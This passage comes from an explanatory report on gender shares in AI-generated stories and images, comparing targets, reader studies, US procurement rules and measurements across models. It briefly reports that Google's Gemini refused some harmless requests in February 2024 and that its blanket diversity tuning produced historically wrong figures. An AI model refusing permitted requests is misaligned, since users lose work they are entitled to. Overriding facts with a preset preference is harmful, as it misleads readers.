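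**Labour statistics** provide a benchmark outside the model that anyone can check. Developers who use them don't have to decide what the gender balance in each job should be, and readers who infer the actual balance from the text will be roughly right. But someone still has to choose a country, a year and a job category, and many categories don't match the words people use. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, started with the 535 occupations in the US figures and found suitable search terms for 96. They dropped categories such as "miscellaneous media and communication workers", and jobs with gendered names, such as tailor and seamstress. The US figures also record only two genders and provide no target for roles that aren't occupations, such as villain.

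**Human writers** provide a target if researchers give them the same prompt as the model and count the women and men among their characters. This separates the bias the model adds from the bias it learned from human writing. If people make 25% of their fictional developers women and the model makes 10%, the model is exaggerating the imbalance in human writing. The comparison also accounts for genre, since human fiction doesn't match the workforce either. But the target depends on which writers the researchers recruit, and it includes any bias those writers have.

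Existing text is cheaper to use for comparison than commissioned stories. Dhamala and colleagues, for example, could compare each model's continuation with the original Wikipedia sentence. In a larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues measured how strongly news text associates occupations with women or men, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Across 685 occupations, the average was 0 for Google News text, 0.08 for US labour statistics and 0.15 for Google Images.

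The last two figures convert to average shares of 46% and 42.5% women. The figure for news does not convert to 50%, because it comes from word embeddings, whose scores Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled so that the most female category scored −1 and the most male scored 1. News text is less male-leaning than images on this scale, but the figure can't serve as a target share.

**The historical record** applies when a text is about real people or a real time and place. The target is then the share of women among the people who were actually there. The strongest argument for this target is that the question has a factual answer. The record also partly applies to requests for the names of real physicists or painters. However, records of ordinary people in distant centuries are often sparse.

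**A share chosen by the user or the application** leaves the decision to whoever knows what the text is for. A novelist may want a crew of women, and Jiang and colleagues give the example of educational texts that should represent all genders equally. Most prompts don't specify a share, however, so the developer has to set a default based on one of the other four targets.

### The argument for parity

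Supporters of parity usually start from the effect on readers. Their argument has three premises:

1. Readers learn from who appears in what they read.
2. What they learn changes their beliefs about people, or choices such as whom to hire.
3. Equal shares would have better effects than the shares the model would otherwise produce.

The best-known test of whether people learn from who appears used images. Kay and colleagues asked people in the US what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of eight search results for each occupation, with the gender balance altered, and asked again. The fitted relation, in percentage points, was:

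later estimate = 7.4 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women shown

Someone who first guessed 20% would answer about 23.5% after a page of only men, 27% after an equal page and 30.5% after a page of only women, so the mix of images moves the answer by at most 7 points. The effect was statistically significant, but Kay and colleagues measured it immediately after the images appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts. They suggest that repeated exposure might add up, based on cultivation theory, the idea from television research that years of viewing shape what people believe about the world.

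The participants' first estimates also followed the true shares closely (R² = 0.72), which left limited room for a page of pictures to improve those estimates.

Effects were larger when people had no prior knowledge. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose four jobs that most Americans have never heard of: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Each of 130 participants saw sets of images for these jobs, some with nine men for every woman and others with equal numbers. Before seeing the images, participants tended to think a man was more likely to hold any of the jobs. Afterwards, they judged a woman more likely 31% of the time for jobs shown with mostly male images and 58% for jobs shown with equal numbers of men and women.

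In the same experiment, participants chose between a female and a male candidate for each job. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing mostly male images and 64% after seeing images with equal numbers of women and men. A statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of this difference to a change in whom participants considered typical for the job.

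These are large effects for a single viewing, but the setting favoured them. The jobs were unfamiliar, the hiring was imaginary, and the participants answered questions about gender just before and just after seeing the pictures, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose. People already have firm ideas about nurses and engineers, so for jobs like these, the 7 points that Kay and colleagues found are probably a better guide to the effect of one exposure.

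The evidence that equal shares would do better is weaker. In the hiring task, equal images led participants to favour women. Vlasceanu and Amodio also tried sets with seven women for every three men, and participants' beliefs and hiring choices then favoured women too. These results support showing a majority of women if the aim is to get more women hired, but the best share for even-handed choices might be below 50%, at least for people who have just seen the pictures. Neither result shows that equal shares are best, so the case for them also requires the value judgment that no gender should be the default.

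### From pictures to generated text

These experiments used photographs, so applying their results to text is an inference. A photograph of a doctor nearly always shows an apparent gender, but a sentence about a doctor can leave it out. To test whether the medium matters, Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 people in the US each look up 22 occupations on Google, from a list of 54, and rate which gender they associated with each one. Some searched for images, others searched for text in Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Those who searched for images reported stronger gender associations than those who searched for text.

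The effect of photographs probably overstates the effect of text, though by an unknown amount. News descriptions of an occupation often don't mention anyone's gender, while a generated story may refer to its engineer as "he" forty times. A reader may also pay more attention to a character over several pages than to a thumbnail photograph.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) tested people who used a language model to help write essays recommending an occupation for the subject of a biography. With a model configured to be biased, 71.4% of the essays recommended a job stereotypical of the subject's gender, compared with 45.0% in a control group and 39.0% with a neutrally configured model. Participants wrote the final text themselves, so the biased help seems to have changed what they recommended.

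That result shows that generated text can affect choices, but the experiment varied the slant of the help with one essay. None of these experiments varied only the share of women across a set of generated stories and then measured what readers believed. The argument that distributional bias in text affects readers therefore still relies on studies of pictures and of text that was biased in a different way.

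### Accuracy and entrenchment

The case for accuracy can start from the same premise as the case for parity, that readers learn about the world from generated text. If they do, stories in which half of all software developers are women will teach them something false. The formula from Kay and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the error. A person who first guessed 20% would answer 27% after seeing a page with equal numbers of women and men, and about 25% after seeing a page with the true share of 21%, so parity adds about 2 points of error. Small effects on readers weaken both the case for parity and this objection to it.

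Accuracy also has a practical appeal. Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one image to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation and to rate the search results. People tended to pick images of the gender that dominates the occupation, and gave higher ratings to pages that showed more of that gender. Evenly balanced results for plumbers would probably get lower ratings, at least at first. Kay and colleagues think much of this drop would disappear if the less common gender looked equally professional. In the images they collected, the women shown as construction workers were often sexualised caricatures.

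A supporter of parity can answer that readers don't treat stories as statistics. That is consistent with the premise that readers learn from who appears, but only if they learn something other than frequencies, such as who could do a job or whether people like themselves belong in it. A girl might know that few electricians are women and still be more willing to become one after reading about several female electricians. Equal shares could then help without misleading anyone about numbers. Testing this would mean measuring beliefs about what is possible, whereas Kay and colleagues measured estimates of how many women there are.

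The main objection to copying the world's shares is that it may help preserve them. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries and counted the women and men in the first 100 results. Countries with more gender inequality had more men in the results, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47, and a repeat in 52 countries gave 0.50. From this and their experiments, they propose a cycle in which inequality shapes the images, the images shape beliefs and hiring, and hiring preserves the inequality.

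The evidence does not establish the whole cycle. The link from inequality to images is a correlation, and a coefficient of 0.5 leaves about three-quarters of the variation between countries unexplained. The link from images to hiring comes from imaginary jobs, and nobody tracked whether real hiring changed. However, the experiment with 130 people fits the idea of preservation rather well. Mostly male images left the existing assumption in place without making beliefs significantly more male, while gender-balanced images overturned it.

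Results can also exaggerate the world's shares instead of copying them. In 2013, Kay and colleagues compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with labour statistics. An occupation that was half female had about 45% women in its images, and male-dominated occupations looked even more male than they were. Just matching these results to labour statistics would have raised the share of women shown in many male-dominated jobs. Kay and colleagues took no position on whether to keep the stereotype, match reality or balance the results, and their description of balance included shares that are only "closer to equal". A developer who worries about both misrepresenting the world and entrenching its imbalances could choose such an intermediate share, although there is no experimental evidence for what it should be.

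### Trying the targets on five requests

No target works for everything people ask a model to write. The table gives the share of women that each target would imply for five requests.

| Request | Parity | Labour statistics | Human writers | Historical record | User or application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse in a bedtime story | 50% | Nearly 90% in the US | Probably mostly women | None | Whatever the parent asks for |
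| A medieval army | 50% | None | Probably nearly all men | Nearly all men among the fighters | Any share, in a fantasy |
| The US Founding Fathers | 50%, which is false | None | 0% in factual writing | 0% | 0%, except in openly alternative history |
| Simulated survey respondents | 50% | Useful only for surveys of workers | The share in a real sample | None for a present-day survey | The share in the population studied |
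| Example patients in medical teaching | 50% | None | The share in existing teaching cases | The share among real patients | Depends on the lesson |

Parity is most attractive for the nurse in the children's story. No fact determines the nurse's gender, nobody will use the story to estimate how many nurses are male, and the child is still forming ideas about jobs. If the stories matched labour statistics, the nurse would be male in about one of every eight or nine. The parent's wishes still come first, so parity doesn't apply if the parent asks for a story about Nurse Tom.

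Such stories can also be judged without a target share. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of generated children's stories, holds that changing the gender of the child a story is written for should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles in it, unless the child's interests call for that. Testing this means comparing stories for girls with stories for boys. A model that made every nurse a woman could pass if nurses appeared equally often in both sets of stories, so this standard can supplement a target share but not replace it.

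The right gender balance for a medieval army depends on what the text is for. An army that is half female is a mistake in a history lesson but a legitimate choice in a fantasy novel. The target also depends on which group the writer counts. A history lesson that describes the whole camp should include women, because they travelled with armies as cooks, laundresses and traders.

For the Founding Fathers, the target share of women is 0%. This target applies to each output individually, so including a woman among the signers of the US Constitution is an error however well the model balances its other output.

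Simulated survey respondents are characters that a model plays so that researchers can estimate how real people would answer. Their gender shares therefore have to match those of the population being studied. Women are about 51% of US adults, so parity works for a general survey, but not for a survey of electricians, who are 2.9% women in the US figures that Döll and colleagues used. Researchers can correct a mismatch afterwards by weighting the answers. If half of the simulated electricians are women, each woman's answer gets a weight of 2.9/50 = 0.058 and each man's gets 97.1/50 = 1.94. Researchers might even prefer to start from equal numbers, because 100 respondents at the true share would include only about three women.

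Example patients are the hardest of the five, because a lesson may need to teach both how common a disease is in each sex and how to recognise it in either. About 1% of breast cancer patients are men. If 100 practice cases follow that rate, students will see only one man and may not learn to recognise the disease in men. Making 50 of the cases men would give them that practice, but they may then greatly overestimate how common the disease is in men. A teacher can include extra male cases and state the true rate, but a model asked for one example patient at a time has no obvious way to do the same.

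Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, attributes differences like these to the aim of the task, which determines whether varied output is good. A question such as who runs Microsoft has a correct answer, so variation is an error. When the aim is to represent people fairly, the error is to converge on one group and leave out the rest. A single prompt can have several aims. When a patient asks about chronic pain, for example, the facts should stay the same but the range of treatments should be wide. Generating example patients also involves several aims, and Dhingra doesn't give a rule for weighing them against each other.

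### The Gemini images of February 2024

In February 2024, soon after Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people, users found that requests for historical figures, which have fixed rather than open answers, often produced people of the wrong race or sex. The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) cited the episode without naming the model, and listed the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings among the altered figures.

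Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want a range. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. Images of people returned that August, at first for paying subscribers.

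The order gives the harsher explanation that the developer had trained the model "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). Both accounts describe a deliberate preference for variety that overrode the historical record, but the order treats the preference itself as a fault, whereas Google faulted only the missing exception.

The episode supports Google's reading at least in that the failures that made the news involved requests whose answers were matters of historical fact. The correction addressed a distributional bias, but it was applied regardless of the request and so produced pointwise errors. The episode is of little help in deciding whether half of the nurses in bedtime stories should be men.

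Adding the exception is hard because a request can determine a person's gender without naming anyone. For example, "a US senator from the 1800s" has to be a man, since no woman served in the Senate before 1922. A system that corrects shares has to recognise such cases before it changes anything. This also applies to text, where a story about the Senate of 1850 can mistakenly include a female senator.

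### The US rules on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", and it does not regulate models sold to anyone else. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

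The order's description of DEI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and its neutrality principle gives DEI as an example of an ideological dogma. Together, these passages could cover a developer who trains a model towards gender parity. However, the order does not specify what the gender share should be or mention labour statistics as a standard.

It is uncertain how the order would apply to stories. The truth-seeking principle concerns requests for facts, so it would rule out a female Founding Father in a history answer but probably not a female engineer in a story. The neutrality principle clearly allows a model to include equal numbers of women and men when a user asks for them. It is less clear whether a developer can make parity the default. Disclosing the default would help, because under the order the government is to let vendors comply by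 disclosing such things as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), specifications and evaluations. Parity training that a developer kept secret would run the greatest risk of violating the principle.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models. They must also add them to existing contracts where practicable, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Every vendor has to supply:

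- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles.

An agency can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's bias tests and how the vendor ran them. The guidance gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. A count of women and men in generated stories could presumably also qualify, but vendors are not required to make one. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too.

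The guidance is worded more mildly than the order. OMB restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that "woke" appears only in the order's title. Axios compared the guidance to how the government would handle high-risk contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, softened the language further in its own contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and unsolicited ideological content,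 and contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the output.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA set 6 November as the date for adding it to the large standing contracts that many agencies buy from. A formal rulemaking still has to follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo states that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and includes templates for writing the principles into solicitations and contracts. Department components can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase.

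In December 2026 the order remains in force. The OMB guidance will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

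## Invented people: who appears when the prompt leaves gender open

In 2020, language models continuing a sentence about a worker usually made the worker a man, but by 2024, popular assistants writing a story about a worker usually made the main character a woman. The ranking of occupations by share of women changed much less than the overall share. Nurses and secretaries were still among the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics among the most likely to be men.

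### Early models

The best-known early measurement is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's base model GPT-3. For each of 388 occupations, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The detective was a", and compared the probabilities of male words like "man" and female words like "woman" coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations, including jobs that need a lot of education, such as banker and legislator, and physically demanding jobs, such as mason. Female words were more likely for midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper.

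Brown and colleagues also averaged the size of the lean over the n occupations:

average bias = (1/n) Σ log(P(female word) / P(male word))

A score of zero would mean no lean toward either gender on average. GPT-3 scored −1.11, so a male word was typically about three times as likely as a female one. Adding "competent" before the occupation moved the score to −2.14, making the male word about 8.5 times as likely. Adding "incompetent" barely changed the score, at −1.15, so the effect came from the praise and not from the presence of an adjective.

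Other large models of the time also leaned male. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports an average of −0.77 on a similar test, or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of male words. For Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* reports that 34.2% of occupations leaned female and the rest male. These figures also depend on which gender words are counted, so they don't show that models were becoming more balanced. Gopher's measured bias was substantially lower when the researchers counted only "male" and "female" than when they used a longer list.

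Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, stated the gender and left the job open. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, beginnings such as "The woman works as a" and collected 7,000 completions for each gender. Eight jobs accounted for half of the women's completions, compared with 16 for the men's. The model made 14% of the women waitresses and 11% nurses.

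Results like these can be converted into a share of women for each job. With equal numbers of women and men, if 11% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses, then women are 11/12 of the nurses, or 92%. After adjusting for the make-up of the US workforce, Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-2's shares followed labour statistics closely but were slightly less extreme. In jobs with less than 25% women, the model's share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high on average. In jobs with more than 75% women, it was 6.5 points too low. They suggest that exceptions, such as male nurses, are too common in the training text because people write more about them.

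This result is compatible with a strong male default. Half of the prompts named a woman, so the experiment fixed the number of women and could only show how GPT-2 distributed them among jobs. When the prompt leaves gender open, the model also determines how many women appear.

### Stories with mostly women

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues studied 79,500 stories about people in 106 occupations. They used open prompts to get the opening and setting of each story and the main character's full name. A program then inferred gender from the name and excluded names that were almost evenly split between women and men. Its labels matched human labels for 98.77% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

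Women were between 65% and just over 80% of the classified characters in most of the ten models. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men did in only five. Chen and colleagues also report that men's median share across occupations was below 20% in every model, so women exceeded 80% in at least half of the occupations in each model. The 35 are therefore probably the occupations where women reached 80% in all ten models.

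The table compares each model with US labour statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. The last two columns give Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is the proportion of pairs of occupations that both rankings put in the same order, minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

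| Model | Women above labour statistics, average | Agreement with labour ranking | Agreement with stereotype ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 points | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.0 points | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.4 points | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2 points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 points | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 points | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.5 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |
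| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 29.2 points | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.5 points | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 points | 0.54 | 0.64 |

In all ten models, the ranking of occupations by share of women is closer to the stereotype ratings than to labour statistics. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 82% of pairs of occupations are in the same order as in the stereotype ratings, compared with 77% for labour statistics. This comparison covers only the order, so a model can make most of its lawyers women and still have a smaller share of women among its lawyers than among its nurses.

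The evidence that models follow stereotypes more closely than labour statistics is limited, even though all ten models showed this pattern. Seven of the models come from Google, so they are hardly ten independent tests, and the difference for GPT-4o is only 0.03. Labour statistics also often combine occupations that the stereotype ratings keep separate, such as writer and author, and this alone could reduce the models' agreement with the labour ranking. The finding that models generate a higher share of women than labour statistics show doesn't depend on this comparison.

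Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, found even larger gaps in some professions. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each write 100 stories about people in each of 20 professions. Only 1% of Gemini's software engineers were men, compared with 80% in labour statistics. Claude 3 Opus wrote no male software engineers or chief executives. But it made every butcher and farmer a man, although more than a quarter of real ones are women.

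The same four models labelled the characters and had to answer either male or female, so the shares count any story that left gender open as one or the other. The prompt also asked for an "inspiring" story, which may have favoured women in professions where they are a minority, because stories about overcoming barriers are an obvious fit. Mirza and colleagues had no version of the prompt without "inspiring" for comparison. A single adjective can affect the balance, as "competent" did when it favoured men in GPT-3's responses.

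Other studies also found a skew toward women, but its size varied. Mickel and colleagues' persona and biography prompts produced more women than men. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found that women were over-represented more often than men across 25 occupations, but the gap was only about 2%.

### One gender per occupation

An overall share of women can hide occupations in which everyone has the same gender. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that most models came close to this pattern.

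Researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, Mistral-medium and DeepSeek V3.1 for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. Each model produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which produced 1,000. Each profile had seven fields, including name, gender, salary and a biography. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender and Gemini 89%.

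The form may contribute to this uniformity. Its first field is the name, so when a model keeps reusing one name for people in an occupation, that name largely determines what it enters in the gender field. The form also requires a gender, whereas a story can leave it out.

The models usually gave an occupation the same majority gender as its real workforce, but they reversed it in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation. In 20 of these reversals, the model made women the majority in an occupation where most workers are men. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23% of chefs in labour statistics. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. But the models made truck drivers, construction workers and electricians more male than they are in reality.

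The average effect on women is harder to determine. For an occupation that is about 36% women, the fitted share of women is 7 to 11 percentage points above labour statistics for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, but about 8 points below for Gemini. The fit for all four models together is 6 points below, even though three of the four are above. When most shares are close to 0% or 100%, a smooth curve describes them poorly, so the counts for each occupation are more informative.

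The results for race show that a model doesn't have to be this uniform. Gemini's profiles were almost as varied by race as the real workforce, although it made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. Across the four models, White workers were under-represented by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by about 9, while Hispanic workers were over-represented by about 17 and Asian workers by about 12.

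### What changed the share

Skewed training text is a good explanation for the early male lean. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested it in *How Far Can Bias Go?* using Dolma, the publicly released training text of the open model OLMo 7B. They looked for gendered words in sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations. Female words were more common than male ones for only 28 of the occupations.

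The base model had learned this pattern and exaggerated it. The average distance from parity was 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in the model's output, on the scale where 0.5 means only one gender appears. Part of this increase may come from the different counting methods. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in the training text, but for the output they counted whole texts and discarded any with words for both genders or neither. A text that is mostly about a man but mentions his wife would add female words to the first count and be left out of the second.

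The later majority of women is harder to explain by the training text, and the main suspected cause is post-training. Chen and colleagues describe their test as a comparison of models with and without it. They gave the story prompt to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and 82% of its main characters were men. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which have had extensive post-training, produced mostly women. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

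A fairer test is to follow one model through its training. Thaler and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo 7B with two later versions, one trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and one then also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation). The base model under-represented women in most occupations. Fine-tuning brought the shares closer to balance, and preference training then raised women above their real share in most occupations. The base model completed statements while the later versions answered questions, so the change of prompt could account for some of the difference.

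Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, kept the prompts more alike. They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which has a third post-training stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The four versions of the model wrote 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 occupations. Another language model labelled the gender, and it chose the wrong one 5.5% of the time in a check on narratives with a known gender. They left out narratives with no stated gender from the analysis.

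The odds that an invented person was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after the preference stage and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The table shows how those increases in odds would change three starting shares of women.

| Women in the base model's output | After fine-tuning | After the preference stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
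| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Multiplying all the odds by the same number raises every share but leaves the occupations in the same order. This would produce the combination in the title *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. But the multipliers are averages, and the odds for individual occupations may have changed by different amounts.

The first increase is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.72 to 3.11. The later increases are less certain, because the intervals for the three stages overlap heavily. The prompts invited the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender can change the answer, so the comparison between stages is more reliable than the shares.

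Post-training explains only part of the skew towards women in OLMo 3, because the base model already gave women a larger share than labour statistics do in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. In a separate study, the base version of the older OLMo 7B leaned the other way. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the contrast. Newer training text may also contain more stories written by earlier assistants, which would pass on their preference for female characters, but neither study tested this.

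It is also unclear what in post-training raises the share of women. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, female words are only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of occupations are associated with men. OLMo 7B's fine-tuning data was 61% male and 39% female, yet training on it increased the share of women. A model that copied these proportions would not have produced the results. However, each count covers a whole dataset, so it could miss a preference for women in the much smaller number of stories.

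Thaler and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the preference data for OLMo 7B. Both the preferred and the rejected answers leaned male, but the average gender imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training makes a model more like the preferred answers and less like the rejected ones, so it could push the model towards women even though men were the majority in both sets, and nothing in the method would stop the shift at parity. Thaler and colleagues didn't test this idea by retraining the model with balanced pairs.

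Decoding settings can strengthen a model's preference for either men or women. In the OLMo 3 experiment, lower temperatures increased the odds that an invented person was a woman. The fitted estimate implies that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 multiplies those odds by about 2.5, roughly as much as fine-tuning did. Thaler and colleagues found that decoding had little practical effect, but their lowest temperature was 0.7. Decoding only exaggerates preferences the model already has, so it can't explain why the preference moved from men to women.

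### Did developers do it on purpose?

Several researchers suspect that companies deliberately trained their models to write about more women. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for an old imbalance. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest something similar about safety training and point to reports of diversity tuning in Gemini. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, describes work by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories over-represented women even in some male-dominated fields, perhaps because of efforts to avoid bias.

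These studies inferred intent from the models' output, without access to the companies' training data or instructions. Google acknowledged tuning Gemini to show a range of people, but its February 2024 explanation was about images. An intentional correction would probably also have affected the most male-dominated jobs, but Claude 3 Opus still made every butcher and farmer a man.

Ordinary post-training may be enough to raise the share of women, without anyone choosing a target. The share rose in the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and Gadhia and colleagues found no surplus of women in the fine-tuning data large enough to explain the rise. This doesn't rule out deliberate tuning at other companies, where both could have contributed.

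### Why studies disagree on the direction

Not every recent study finds more women. Jiang and colleagues found that uncorrected open models tend to exaggerate the workforce's gender differences across 14 US occupations. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) had models write short stories based on psychological attributes instead of occupations. On average, 61% of the gender cues in those stories were male and 39% female. The table includes these results with the others.

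| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-3, 2020 | Supply the next word after an occupation | Male words likelier for 83% of occupations |
| Thaler and colleagues | OLMo 7B, base version, 2024 | Continue a statement about a worker | Fewer women than in the workforce |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten assistants, 2024 and early 2025 | Open a story and name the main character | Mostly women |
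| van der Linden and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, Mistral-medium, DeepSeek V3.1 | Fill in a worker's profile | Usually one gender per occupation |
| Jiang and colleagues | Small open models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Give the gender of a worker | Workforce differences exaggerated |
| *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* | Several, including GPT-4o-mini | Write a story around a psychological attribute | More male than female cues |

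Model size alone does not seem to explain why some studies find more women than men. Some of those studies used large commercial assistants, but Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are small open models, also wrote mostly about women in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' study includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet women were 79% of the characters when Che and colleagues had it write stories about people with various occupations.

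The direction of the gender imbalance clearly depends on the task. When GPT-4o mini wrote about people with occupations, its share of women exceeded labour statistics by an average of 22 percentage points. In its stories about psychological attributes, 65% of the gender cues were male, the highest figure of any model in that study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second counts cues throughout the text and not just those for the main character. Döll and colleagues also found large differences between tasks.

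Some of the disagreement arises because the studies test different jobs. A model can exaggerate the workforce's gender differences and still produce too many women overall, by making nearly all nurses, teachers and lawyers women and nearly all truck drivers men. A study with many manual jobs on its list will then report too few women, and a study with many professional jobs will report too many.

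A model's release date matters mainly because assistants with heavy post-training replaced base models in everyday use. The 2024 base model OLMo 7B still leaned male, while its post-trained version leaned female. The newest models in these studies are Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and OLMo 3, all from 2025. There appear to be no published counts of this kind for the leading models of late 2026. The two OLMo generations differed, so the successors to these 2025 models may not have the same gender balance.

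## Texts that leave gender unstated

Most studies of invented workers either required a gender or dropped the texts without one. A model can write a whole story about an engineer without stating the engineer's gender, by repeating "the engineer" or a name, or by using "they". For an animal, the model can also use "it". Such texts are sometimes so common that the share of women depends mainly on whether the denominator includes these texts.

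A text without "he" or "she" may have a non-binary character, or one whose gender the writer left open. The writer may also be avoiding gender on purpose, as when a teacher complains about "a student" and "their" essay so that nobody can tell who it was. Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues (2025) separate the same three uses of gender-neutral pronouns in *Beyond She and He*. Ye and Arnold (2026) point out in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure* that people who choose "they" as their own pronoun are often, but not always, non-binary.

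A model may leave an invented character's gender unstated because there is no reason to mention it, or because its training discourages mentioning it. Both causes can produce identical stories, since the character has no gender beyond what the text states.

Models can write non-binary characters on request. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT used "they" in all 40 responses about a character specified as non-binary. When the prompts left gender open, it used "she" in 22 responses, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in 3. Excluding the 3 characters without a pronoun raises the share of women only from 55% to 59%.

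### The Riley stories

It mattered much more in an earlier experiment. Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, asked for a short biographical sketch of Riley, who was bullied in high school. Riley is a common name for both girls and boys, and the prompt contained no pronouns. He sent the prompt 50 times each to ChatGPT, Google Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI in March and April 2023.

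Of 197 sketches, 90 used "they", 52 avoided pronouns almost entirely, 43 used "he" and 12 used "she". Girls and women were 6% of all the Rileys but 22% of those with a gendered pronoun. Nearly all the gendered pronouns came from Bard, while ChatGPT and Bing's "balanced" mode mostly used "they". Bing's "creative" mode kept repeating the name and twice wrote "Rileyself".

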